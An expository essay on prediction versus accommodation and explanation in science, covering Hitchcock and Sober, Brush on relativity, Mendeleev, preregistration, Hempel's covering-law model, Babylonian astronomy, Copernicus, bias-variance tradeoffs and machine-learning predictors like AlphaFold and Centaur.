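Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use this to explain when prediction matters. Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest. Annie Accommodator fits her theory to all the data. Outsiders who know nothing else have reason to trust Penny more, because an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the data she had not seen. If they can examine both theories and compute both scores, the scores are enough, and knowing who predicted and who accommodated adds nothing. The same is true if Penny and Annie propose the same theory. Accommodation can also be harmless, as when someone measures a desk with a tape and concludes that it is about 150 centimetres wide.

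Douglas and Magnus doubt that a formula can replace prediction in practice, since Akaike's method works only under particular assumptions and scientists never have perfect knowledge. They also discuss Paul Churchland's example of a neural network, a program that learns from examples to tell rocks from mines by their sonar echoes. A network with too much internal structure can store every training example and still fail on new echoes. The obvious way to detect this problem is to test the network on echoes it wasn't trained on.

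Some recent results suggest that the link between close fitting and bad prediction is looser than Hitchcock and Sober's argument implies. *What is overfitting* (2021) quotes the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin's finding that models which fit noisy data exactly do not necessarily predict badly. If so, an exact fit is weaker evidence that a model will predict badly than statisticians had supposed, at least for some models. Testing a model on new data is still valuable because it measures predictive accuracy directly.

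### What physicists and chemists gave credit for

General relativity offers a test of whether scientists value prediction for its own sake, because it solved an old problem about Mercury's motion and also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight before anyone had observed it. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, searched the technical literature to see which success physicists gave more weight to. In the first two or three years after the 1919 eclipse, most physicists who commented in print weighted the two equally. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to regard Mercury as the stronger evidence, because the measurements were more accurate and the calculation drew on a deeper part of the theory. In the later technical literature, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who said that light-bending was better evidence because it was predicted in advance, and he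 cites one astronomer, Donald Menzel, who said something similar.

Brush also explains how an old fact can be better evidence than a new one. Astronomers had had decades to explain Mercury's motion with Newton's law, and had done so only by making implausible assumptions. Nobody had yet looked for a rival explanation of the bending of light. After 1919, critics proposed that a thin outer atmosphere around the Sun was refracting the starlight. In *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution*, Brush (2010) reports the reply that an atmosphere dense enough to do this would slow passing comets, which are not slowed. Such proposals had failed by about 1930. People can judge how strongly a fact supports a theory only if they know how well the best rival can explain it, and with a new fact they have to wait to find out.

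A new prediction can also influence the people who test it. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted at the head of Mayo's chapter *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, observes that scientists prize predictions because they fear that theorists will adjust their theories to fit known results. But when the prediction comes first, the experimenter knows what result the theorist expects. Arthur Eddington, who led the British eclipse observations, was already convinced of Einstein's theory, and astronomers suspected him of choosing the measurements that suited it. The results that did not fit came from an instrument damaged by the Sun's heat, and philosophers still disagree about whether discarding them was justified. Observers from the Lick Observatory in California settled many astronomers' doubts with new measurements at the 1922 eclipse.

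Dellsén turns this worry into an argument for accommodation. A scientist who has staked a reputation on a prediction has a motive to fake or trim the data, and may do it without realising. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 French scientists reported seeing its effects, though it does not exist. A scientist who collects data before having a hypothesis has no such motive, so all else being equal the data are more likely to be accurate. Dellsén claims only that both accommodation and prediction have advantages, not that those of accommodation are greater. Neither worry applies to old facts that a theorist did not use. Le Verrier could not have trimmed his figures for Mercury to suit a theory Einstein published 56 years later, and if Einstein did not use them, he did not bend his theory to suit them either.

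Brush admits that the comparison between Mercury and light-bending is not quite fair, since the two differ in more than their dates. But other cases support the same conclusion. In 1819 Siméon Poisson, who was judging a prize essay by Augustin Fresnel, worked out that Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. Worrall found no sign in the judges' reports that the confirmation of this prediction impressed them more than Fresnel's explanation of patterns known for decades.

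The periodic table is the disputed case. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements by atomic weight, saw that their properties recurred, and left gaps for undiscovered elements. In 1871 he described three of the missing elements in detail. Chemists discovered gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886, and all three matched his descriptions. Maher argues that confidence in the third prediction rose sharply after the first two succeeded. He reasons that adding two elements to 62 could not explain the rise, so chemists must have been impressed that the two had been predicted. Chemists had little faith in Mendeleev's method beforehand, which fits Maher's account of the coins. When John Newlands presented a similar scheme in 1866, someone asked whether he had tried arranging the elements alphabetically.

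Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, find little evidence that chemists were generally sceptical of Mendeleev's table before gallium was discovered in 1875, or that their attitude changed dramatically afterwards. His first table, published in 1869, already had question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70, where scandium (44.6), gallium (69.2) and germanium (72) later went, so chemists could never judge the table on known elements alone. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882 jointly with Lothar Meyer, who had made no significant predictions, and its president did not mention Mendeleev's predictions in his speech. Akeroyd (2003), in a reply with the same title, says that Scerri and Worrall make too much of this omission. Scerri and Worrall also argue that finding a place for argon, a gas that Mendeleev had not foreseen, mattered as much as any of the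 predictions.

Brush thought that chemists gave Mendeleev's predictions extra weight, though he had found no such preference elsewhere. *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table* agrees, but on the ground that the successes showed that the connections in the table were real, which is weak predictivism again. Pulkkinen (2018), in *The Value of Completeness*, makes prediction harder to separate from accommodation. Mendeleev relied on a row of the table that summarised the elements' known oxides to work out his predictions, so accommodation made them possible. According to *Mendeleev's predictions*, he also made eleven predictions without elaboration, which did less well than the three famous ones. Anyone who argues, as Whewell did, that success cannot be luck has to count those too.

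### Writing the prediction down first

Some researchers now preregister their predictions. Before they collect data, they file a dated statement of their hypothesis and how they will analyse the results. Anyone can then check whether the hypothesis they report is the one they set out to test.

In 1959 Leslie Kish described the problem that preregistration addresses. Investigators had compared many features of infant care, such as nursing, weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting and adjustment to school, and reported several strong correlations. Suppose they had compared 10 features with 20 traits, making 200 pairs. If none of the pairs were related, and the investigators accepted any result that chance would produce one time in twenty, they should still expect about ten "discoveries". A reader who sees only those ten is in the same position as the fraudster's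 last 100 customers. Mayo defends fitted hypotheses in cases like the urn, but in cases like this one she supports a ban on constructing hypotheses after the trial.

This turns weak predictivism into a rule. The date on the form matters only because it lets readers tell how many hypotheses the researchers could have chosen from after seeing the results. A reader who had all 200 correlations and a list of every analysis could correct for that choice without the date. Researchers can get the same benefit by setting aside part of the data, building the hypothesis from the rest, and then testing it on the part set aside. The data can be years old, as long as nobody used that part in building the hypothesis. Clayton Peterson has drawn on Hitchcock and Sober's argument to recommend that psychologists use this method and repeat experiments.

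Preregistration also leaves some of the dangers in place. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it, and then announces the known result as a prediction, which could be preregistered like any other. Dellsén argued in 2025 that researchers who have publicly committed themselves to a hypothesis have more reason to want the data to agree with it. A registered plan does not stop them from inventing measurements. The remedy is for others to repeat the work, as the Lick observers did for Eddington. Dellsén thinks a scientific community does best with both predictors and accommodators, especially where the subject is politically charged. Critics often fault climate scientists for adjusting their models to fit existing records, but nobody can reasonably accuse them of having faked those records to suit a model that did not yet exist.

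## Whether every explanation is a possible prediction

Philosophers have also disagreed about whether explaining an event and predicting it use the same reasoning. The standard view in the 1950s was that they do, and that the only difference is whether the reasoner already knows the event happened.

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, worked this view out from simple examples. When someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury first drops a little and then rises fast. To explain this, they deduce it from two kinds of premise. Some premises state the conditions in this particular case:

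- The thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury.
- Somebody plunges it into hot water.

The others are general laws:

- Glass and mercury both expand when they get hotter.
- Mercury expands considerably more than glass does.
- Glass conducts heat slowly.

The water heats the glass first. The tube expands while the mercury is still cool, so the mercury has more room and its surface drops. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass, so its surface rises.

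Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The statement that the event occurred must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must be testable, be true, and include at least one general law that the deduction needs. Philosophers call this the covering-law model because explaining an event means showing that a law covers it.

Anyone who knew these premises before the thermometer touched the water could have used the same deduction to predict what the mercury would do. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who knew its premises in time could have predicted the event from them. Philosophers call this link between explanation and prediction the symmetry thesis. By this standard, someone who says that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed has not fully explained the accident, since nobody could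 have deduced it from those facts alone.

According to Douglas, the thesis was attractive because many philosophers had suspected that explanation belonged to metaphysics or theology, but few objected to prediction, and on this account an explanation is only a prediction made after the event. Hempel had already applied the model to historians' explanations in 1942. The debate that followed lasted for decades, and *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) calls it fruitless.

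If the symmetry thesis is true, the complaint that a field "cannot predict anything" is partly a complaint about its explanations. Suppose a historian attributes a revolution to a bad harvest and an empty treasury. Nobody could have deduced from those two facts alone that a revolution was coming, so according to the thesis the historian has not fully explained it.

But the thesis does not require that anybody had the premises in time. The philosopher Michael Scriven, who attacked the thesis, gave the example of a bridge that collapses from metal fatigue. Inspectors can rule out an excessive load and outside damage, and they can find signs of fatigue, but they know that the fatigue was severe enough only because the bridge fell. Hempel replied in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that this is only a limit on what people knew. Someone who had known how severe the fatigue was could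 have predicted the collapse. This is a fair defence, but it makes the thesis much less useful for criticising a field that forecasts badly. Its researchers may still explain well, because the facts they need often become known only afterwards.

Hempel also split the thesis into two claims: every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the claim about explanations and left the claim about predictions open.

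### Predictions that explain nothing

Suppose a storm always follows a sharp drop in the reading of a working barometer. From this law and a sharp drop today, a sailor can deduce that a storm is coming. The deduction fits the covering-law model, but the drop does not explain the storm because, as Salmon points out in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, atmospheric conditions cause both. Pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on a storm. Salmon finds the same defect in the tide rules that sailors used before Newton.

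In Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example, the pole causes the shadow, but the deduction also works in reverse. Suppose a 10-metre pole stands on level ground and the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow's length is the pole's height divided by the tangent of the Sun's angle, or 10 ÷ 0.577, which is about 17.3 metres. This deduction explains the shadow's length. Someone who has measured only the shadow can multiply 17.3 by 0.577 and deduce that the pole is about 10 metres tall. That is a sound prediction about a pole nobody has measured, but it doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

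Bas van Fraassen answered with a story about a tower whose builder wanted it to cast a shadow of a certain length. He argued that in this case the shadow does explain the height. Kitcher replies in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* that the builder's plans explain the height, and that mentioning the shadow helps only by revealing those plans.

Hempel discussed a medical example like the barometer. Koplik spots are small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. A doctor who sees them can predict a fever, but nobody would say that the spots caused it. Hempel suggested that people hesitate to call the spots an explanation because they doubt that measles always follows them. Injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce spots without the illness, and then there would be no strict law to use in an explanation. The same reply would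 deal with the barometer, since a pump can lower its reading, but not with the flagpole, because the law about light is just as strict whichever way someone does the calculation.

He met that difficulty in the case of the pendulum. A simple pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing out and back, is

T = 2π√(l/g),

where l is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the length is 100 centimetres, the period is about 2 seconds, and anyone who knows that the period is 2 seconds can deduce the length. Most people would say that the length explains the period and not the reverse, perhaps because they can change the length at will and the period then changes with it. Hempel was unconvinced, since people can also change the period at will, by changing the length. But this reply concedes that they have to change the length to do it. If they took the pendulum to the Moon, where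 gravity is about a sixth as strong, its period would be nearly 5 seconds and its length would be the same.

A person can also predict without any law. Salmon imagines trying many figs from one tree, finding them all tasteless, and warning a friend who is about to eat another. The warning is reasonable, but the earlier figs do not explain why the next one is tasteless. In another of his examples, the deduction uses a true but irrelevant law. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones has been taking his wife's, so John Jones will not become pregnant. These cases are enough to reject the claim that every prediction is a possible explanation.

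### Explanations of unlikely events

Scriven's best-known objection to the claim that every explanation could have served as a prediction concerns paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, and most of them do not. According to Salmon, about 25 per cent of untreated latent cases lead to paresis.

Of 1,000 people with untreated latent syphilis, about 250 will develop paresis. A doctor who knows nothing else about them does best by predicting "no paresis" for each, and will be right for about 750. If the mayor is one of the 1,000 and develops paresis, the doctor's forecast for him was wrong, but the doctor can now explain his illness by pointing to the untreated syphilis. The probability that he would develop paresis was 0.25 before he fell ill, but given that he has it, the probability that he had syphilis is 1.

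Salmon points out that the paresis case is no objection to the thesis as applied to deductive explanations, since anyone who knew the premises could have inferred the conclusion. The case counts only against versions of the thesis that cover explanations using statistical laws, such as Hempel's in the 1960s. His main example was a patient who recovers quickly from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Most such patients recover, so the recovery was to be expected, though not certain. Hempel held that every acceptable explanation of an event must show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. Syphilis does not make paresis probable, so by this rule it does not explain the mayor's illness.

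Hempel defended his rule with a comparison. Only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's win by saying that he had bought a ticket. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because whether buying a ticket explains the win depends on which question people are asking. Van Fraassen holds that someone who asks why a thing happened is asking why it happened rather than something else. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than bakeries, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anyone.

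Syphilis explains why the mayor has paresis when his neighbour, who never had syphilis, does not. It does not explain why the mayor has paresis when 750 other people with untreated syphilis do not. Scriven is right about the first question and Hempel about the second. Similarly, buying a ticket explains why the lottery winner did better than people who had no ticket, but not why he did better than the other ticket-holders.

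Hempel also argued that the explanation from syphilis is incomplete. He compared it with skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation, which most exposed people do not get. Suppose that some people are sensitive to radiation, and that every sensitive person who gets a strong dose develops cancer. Before the cancer appears, a doctor knows only about the exposure. Once it appears, the doctor can infer that the patient was sensitive, and can deduce the cancer from the sensitivity and the exposure together. With an independent test for sensitivity, the doctor could have predicted the cancer. Some unknown trait might likewise distinguish the 250 people who get paresis from the 750 who do not. This is a good reason to look for such a trait, but until somebody finds it, its existence is a guess, whereas doctors already know that syphilis was a cause of the mayor's illness.

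In some cases there may be no hidden trait to find. Hempel accepted that some of the basic laws of physics are statistical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* discuss a cat that dies after someone introduces a radioactive source and one of the source's atoms decays. Suppose the chance of a decay in the time available was 10 per cent. The source still explains the death, although nobody could have predicted it, however much they knew. By Hempel's rule, the source would explain the death if the chance were 90 per cent but not if it were 10, even though the cat would die in the same way in both cases.

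Hempel noticed another odd consequence of his rule. Ten tosses of a fair coin can produce 1,024 different sequences, all equally likely. Once one has come up, the rule lets us explain why any particular one of the others didn't, because the chance of its not coming up was 1,023 in 1,024. But saying that none of the other 1,023 came up is the same as saying which one did, and that one had a probability of only 1 in 1,024. So the rule lets us explain the absence of each of the other sequences, but not the absence of them all. Hempel accepted this as an unavoidable feature of statistical explanation. Someone who doesn't already think that explaining an event means showing it was probable has more reason to give up the rule.

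### Explanation sketches

Most explanations people give contain no laws. Hempel's general reply was that these are shortened or unfinished versions of explanations that do. Someone who says the butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan has left out a law, but this does no harm because everybody knows it. Hempel said in 1942 that historians usually offer explanation sketches, which indicate vaguely what the laws and conditions might be and need further research to fill them in.

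Hempel and Oppenheim gave an example from the autumn of 1946, when cotton prices fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers reported that a large speculator in New Orleans had begun to sell because he feared that his holdings were too big, and that smaller speculators had panicked and followed him. This explanation relied on the law of supply and demand and on assumptions about how people behave when they might lose money. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that nobody could yet state such laws precisely, so the explanation was incomplete.

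Scriven argued that some explanations are complete as they stand. If you catch the table with your knee and knock over an ink bottle, you know why the carpet is stained. He thought a caveman could be just as certain of this explanation, since discovering the laws of elasticity and inertia has made it no more certain. Hempel answered that the caveman would be relying on a general assumption, perhaps that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, which is false because mercury leaves no stain. Hempel is right that causal claims rely on assumptions about similar cases, and that these can be wrong. But this does not show that the explanation is incomplete until somebody can deduce the stain from strict laws. People are much surer that the knee caused the stain than they are of any law precise enough for that deduction.

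Kitcher describes Hempel's strategy as separating what people say when they explain something from the full argument behind it. The problem is that a defender of the model can then call any explanation without laws a sketch of one that has them, even if nobody ever fills it in. The strategy also makes the symmetry thesis less effective as a criticism of fields such as history. A historian can agree that an account of a revolution is a sketch and question whether most explanations outside physics are more than sketches.

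Hempel did make one point that helps historians, which is that in both history and astronomy, people can explain only stated facts about an event, such as how long it lasted. He agreed with critics who say that nobody can completely explain an event such as the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, since a complete description would have to include the temperature of the lava at every point and the present location of each victim's remains. But the same is true of a solar eclipse.

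### Causes, and new predictions

The main successor to the covering-law model holds that explaining an event means identifying what caused it and, where possible, how. This handles all the standard cases. Atmospheric conditions cause the storm and the barometer's reading does not, the pole casts the shadow, and syphilis causes paresis even though most people with syphilis don't develop it. In the version outlined in the *Notes*, one event explains another if both occurred, the later one would not have occurred without the earlier one, and there was some chance that the earlier one would lead to the later one. The mayor's syphilis and paresis pass this test. The *Notes* restrict it to cases where no backup cause would have produced the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes the accounts philosophers have developed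 since about 1990.

Some good explanations don't name a cause. Douglas repeats an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If someone throws a bundle of sticks into the air and photographs them, more of them will be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because there are many more ways for a stick to be horizontal than vertical.

By 1970 most philosophers had abandoned the symmetry thesis, and many had lost interest in prediction. When Hempel reprinted the 1948 paper in 1965, he left out a paragraph saying that explanation matters because of its potential use in prediction. Douglas thinks this neglect of prediction went too far. She cites J. D. Trout's argument that the feeling of understanding can come from hindsight and overconfidence. Once people know how something turned out, they settle on a story they would never have thought of beforehand. Without predictions to test it, a satisfying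 but false story is hard to detect.

In 2009 Douglas proposed a weaker connection between explanation and prediction. An explanation need not have enabled anyone to predict the event it explains, but it must help people make new, testable predictions. They need not deduce these predictions, and may reach them by analogy or by working out how the same cause would act elsewhere. A forecaster who attributes rain to low pressure will predict rain on some days that turn out dry, and will learn that temperature and moisture matter too. Douglas uses the same argument against Scriven's claim that evolutionary biologists explain without predicting.

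The paresis case is consistent with this proposal. Doctors who attribute paresis to untreated syphilis can't say which of their 1,000 patients will develop it. But they can make two testable predictions, that every new patient with paresis has had syphilis and that people who receive penicillin in time will not develop paresis.

Douglas tests her proposal on Rudyard Kipling's stories about how animals came to look as they do. In one, a crocodile pulls a young elephant's nose until it stretches into a trunk. She says that such stories either give no clear prediction or give one that soon fails. These are different faults. Someone could infer from the elephant story that animals pass on stretched or damaged body parts to their young. That is testable, and it is false, since puppies are born with tails even after many generations of docking. A person who believed the story before anyone had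 checked would be mistaken, but not unscientific. Douglas says that in such cases people must give up an explanation once its predictions have clearly and widely failed, however much it seems to explain.

She also considers events that happen only once. If someone says that a fairy caused an event and will never return, there is nothing to check. The Big Bang also happened only once, but cosmologists who use it to explain the present universe can predict the radiation left over from it and the pattern in that radiation. People can therefore test an explanation of a one-time event if the proposed cause would have had other effects that they can still look for. The philosopher Carol Cleland has argued that scientists who study the past mostly work this way.

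Someone could still make the fairy story testable by adding an unrelated claim, like Popper's about the juicy plums. So Douglas's proposal must also require that the new predictions come from the explanatory part of the account.

Even with that condition, Douglas's proposal excludes some true explanations. Suppose a band of Stone Age hunters left a camp because two of them had quarrelled, and the quarrel left no trace. An archaeologist who guessed this would be right, but nobody could derive a testable prediction from the guess. Douglas would call the explanation unscientific. This is reasonable, because the archaeologist could not tell it apart from many other stories that fit the abandoned camp equally well, but the explanation would still be true.

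## Accurate prediction without understanding

In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that the astronomers of ancient Babylon could forecast eclipses and the movements of the planets very well without understanding why they happened. The Greek thinkers of Ionia, on the west coast of modern Turkey, had many ideas about what the heavenly bodies were and how they worked, but could forecast almost nothing. Toulmin concluded that forecasting is an application of science and not its core.

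### Forecasting an eclipse from a list

A lunar eclipse happens when the full Moon passes through the Earth's shadow. Most full moons miss the shadow because the Moon's path across the sky is tilted about 5 degrees from the Sun's. The paths cross at two points, called nodes, and the full Moon enters the shadow only when it is near one of them.

Two cycles therefore have to coincide. The Moon is full every 29.53059 days and returns to the same node every 27.21222 days. The first cycle repeats 223 times in 6,585.32 days, and the second happens to repeat 242 times in almost the same period, 6,585.36 days. So 18 years and 11 days after an eclipse, the Moon is full again in almost the same position relative to the node, and another eclipse occurs. Astronomers now call this period the saros.

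A clerk who had never heard of the Earth's shadow could forecast eclipses using the 223-month period. The clerk lists the months when eclipses occurred during one period and adds 223 months to each to get a list for the next. A complete list has 38 months when an eclipse is possible, of which 33 come six months after the previous one and five come five months after. Some of the predicted eclipses will not be visible from the same place, because the period is a third of a day longer than a whole number of days. An eclipse seen at midnight in Babylon recurs at about eight in the morning, when the Moon is below the horizon there. The clerk can also learn from the records that an eclipse returns to roughly the same time of day after three periods, or about 54 years.

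Someone who knows about the shadow can also calculate, centuries ahead, when the rule will fail. The two totals differ by 0.036 of a day, during which the Moon moves about half a degree relative to the node. After several dozen returns, the full Moon misses the dark part of the shadow altogether, and the clerk forecasts an eclipse that doesn't happen.

Babylonian astronomers used the same method for the planets. To find when Venus would next appear, they looked up the date of its appearance eight years earlier and subtracted four days. For Saturn they went back 59 years.

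### Whether the Babylonians had theories

Historians who study the tablets object to calling this work mere technique. By the last centuries BC, astronomers in Babylon and Uruk calculated with rules that nobody could have copied from a list of past observations. One set of instructions lets the user find where in the zodiac Jupiter will next reach a given stage of its cycle, such as its first appearance before dawn.

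If Jupiter last reached that stage between 9 degrees of Cancer and 9 degrees of Scorpius, the user adds 30 degrees. If the result is past 9 Scorpius, the user multiplies the excess by 1.125. For example, adding 30 degrees to 20 Libra gives 20 Scorpius, which is 11 degrees past the boundary. Multiplying 11 by 1.125 gives about 12.4, so the next appearance will be at about 21.4 Scorpius. In the other zones the user adds 33.75 or 36 degrees.

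The four zones are 120, 53, 135 and 52 degrees long. Dividing each length by the size of the steps in that zone gives 120/30 + 53/33.75 + 135/36 + 52/33.75 steps for one trip round the zodiac, which is exactly 391/36, or about 10.86. So Jupiter makes 391 appearances in 36 trips, which take 427 years. The astronomers almost certainly got this ratio by combining shorter periods, then designed the zones to fit it.

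In 2016 the historian Mathieu Ossendrijver reported an even more abstract method, recorded on tablets from between about 350 and 50 BC. To find how far Jupiter travels in 60 days, the astronomers averaged its starting and finishing speeds, 0.2 and 0.158 degrees a day, and multiplied by 60 to get 10.75 degrees. This is equivalent to finding the area under a graph of speed against time, an idea historians had credited to scholars in fourteenth-century Europe.

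*The place of theory in Babylonian astral science* (Steele 2025) reports that specialists all consider Babylonian astronomy a science, while some other scholars hold that science was a uniquely Greek invention. Much of their disagreement is about whether the Babylonians had theories or only fitted numbers to data. Rochberg (2024), in *Astronomy, Ṭupšarrūtu, and Knowledge in the Cuneiform World*, criticises historians who treat Greek science as the model for all other science. Rochberg (2018) discusses how Babylonian astronomers reasoned with models.

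These objections weaken Toulmin's history more than his argument. Whoever designed the Jupiter rule knew how the size of each step depends on the planet's place in the zodiac, so they partly understood its motion. But they calculated good positions without knowing that Jupiter orbits the Sun, or that its speed changes smoothly rather than at four boundaries. Babylonian scholars also had explanations: they took events in the sky as signs from the gods, and often connected a sign with its meaning by a resemblance. When they found water in a sacrificed sheep's gall bladder, for example, they expected a flood. But these explanations did not make the astronomers' calculations more accurate.

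Babylonian scholars also looked for periods in floods, market prices and enemy attacks, and Toulmin noted that they tried to forecast earthquakes and plagues of locusts. A forecaster who doesn't know why eclipses recur has to try the method on locusts and see it fail, because the numbers alone give no reason to doubt that locust plagues recur in the same way.

### Copernicus and the tables

A theory can also be closer to the truth than its rival without predicting much better. Copernicus published his Sun-centred theory in 1543, and Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that for decades it predicted the planets' positions hardly better than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one.

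In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, Gingerich (1975) calculated where the planets really were in the sixteenth century and compared their positions with the published tables. The older tables sometimes put Mars 5 degrees from its true place, and in 1625 the error in Copernican tables still reached nearly 5 degrees. Copernicus's theory was no simpler in its details either, since he needed 18 circles to calculate positions along the zodiac and Ptolemy needed 15. Gingerich thinks Copernicus was struck by a different kind of simplicity. In Copernicus's system the relative sizes of the planets' orbits are fixed, whereas an astronomer using Ptolemy's could enlarge or shrink each one separately.

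Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* disputes Kuhn's claim using the notebooks of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who compared both theories with his own observations between 1564 and 1601. Copernicus's theory was closer in 116 of 148 comparisons for the positions of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn along the zodiac. Ptolemy's was closer in 54 of 73 comparisons for the Sun, 19 of 30 for Venus, and 84 of 132 for how far the three outer planets stood above or below the Sun's path. The article concludes that astronomers had a purely observational reason to prefer Copernicus.

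The notebooks show that Kuhn overstated his case, since Copernicus's advantage on the outer planets was often more than a degree. But the comparisons are not independent, because the error in a planet's table changes slowly. All 16 comparisons for Mars in 1591 favoured Copernicus, and all 15 for Saturn in 1600 favoured Ptolemy, by 2 to 5 arcminutes. The notebooks were not printed until the twentieth century, so few of Copernicus's early followers could have relied on them.

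More accurate tables of planetary positions could not have shown that the Earth moves. Tycho believed that the Sun circles a motionless Earth and that the other planets circle the Sun. If his system and Copernicus's used the same circles, they would predict exactly the same positions for every planet, because they differ only in which body stands still. Crupi (2023) quotes the physicist Carlo Rovelli's remark that Kepler trusted Copernicus's theory before it predicted better than Ptolemy's. Kepler later replaced the circles with ellipses, and his predictions were far more accurate than anyone's before him. Someone in 1543 who judged theories only by their current accuracy would have had little reason to work on Copernicus's theory, which led to Kepler's.

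### A false model that predicts better

Copernicus predicted badly partly because his circles were wrong. In statistics, even a model of exactly the right form can predict worse than a false one. Galit Shmueli explained why in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). Suppose a researcher fits a model to a sample and uses it to predict new cases. The average squared error of the predictions has three parts:

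expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is variation that nobody could predict from the variables in use. Bias is how far the model's predictions would be from the truth on average if it were refitted to many different samples, and variance is how much those predictions would change from one sample to the next. Someone who wants an explanation tries to make the bias as small as possible, while someone who wants forecasts tries to reduce the total error and may accept a little bias to remove more variance.

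Suppose that people's test scores rise by 0.2 for each unit of a variable such as sleep, standardised to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 1, and the researcher has 20 observations and already knows the average score.

- **Leaving sleep out.** For a person whose sleep is x, the prediction is wrong by 0.2x. The average of x² is 1, so the squared bias averages 0.2² = 0.04. The researcher has nothing to estimate, so the variance is 0. The expected error is 1 + 0.04 = 1.04.
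- **Including sleep.** The bias is 0, but the researcher has to estimate the effect from the sample. The variance of that estimate is the noise divided by the number of observations, 1/20 = 0.05. The expected error is 1 + 0.05 = 1.05.

The model without sleep is false but predicts better. With 20 observations, estimates of sleep's effect scatter around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so nearly one researcher in five would conclude that sleep lowers scores. The model with sleep overfits even though its form is correct.

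The false model's advantage is small, and more data would remove it. The two models tie at 25 observations, and at 100 the true one predicts better, 1.01 to 1.04. Shmueli notes that leaving out a real cause is most likely to improve prediction when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the effect is weak, or the missing variable is closely correlated with one that stays in. In those conditions, comparing the models' predictions is not enough to tell a researcher whether sleep matters.

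More data of the same kind will not always show which explanation is right. Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, gives the example of molecules that attach to and detach from a binding site until the amount attached levels off. That final amount depends only on the ratio of the attachment and detachment rates, so measuring it cannot distinguish a process from one in which both rates are ten times higher. A scientist who understands why the predictions agree will know to measure earlier, while the amount is still rising.

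### Networks that predict proteins, weather and choices

Some machine-learning models now predict very accurately without containing an explicit theory of their subject. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which uses a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the shape the protein folds into. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports that the AlphaFold database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

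Biologists also want to know how a protein chain folds into its shape. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral and colleagues tested whether the intermediate steps of structure-predicting programs resemble how real proteins fold. The programs identified folding pathways less well than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length. That year James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold could distinguish good candidate structures from bad ones without the evolutionary comparisons it normally relies on. This suggests that AlphaFold has captured something about which shapes are stable, even if it does not reproduce how proteins reach them.

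Weather forecasters now use AI models alongside models that solve the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into daily operation in February 2025, and the American weather agency NOAA followed that December. The AI models are more accurate than the physics-based ones on many standard measures and need far less computing. They learn from reconstructions of past weather, which meteorologists make by combining observations with a physics-based model, so their training data reflects some of the physics.

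Two experiments tested how much of the physics AI weather models capture. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam disturbed the atmosphere in one model, for example by heating the tropics, and got physically realistic responses. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from another model's training data. That model could not forecast Category 5 storms from what it had learned about weaker ones. It did better when the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, because it could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

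In psychology, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a model of human choices, in *Nature* in July 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. They kept back the records of a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur estimated the probability of each possible next choice from the description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far.

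The score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the psychologists' own specialised models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64, 57 and 56 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in almost every experiment.

Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well but question whether it is a model of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the text describing the tasks, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on some of them. It may have been using patterns in people's sequences of choices, such as a habit of repeating the last one. Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur produce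 whole series of choices without correcting it after each one, and found that its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

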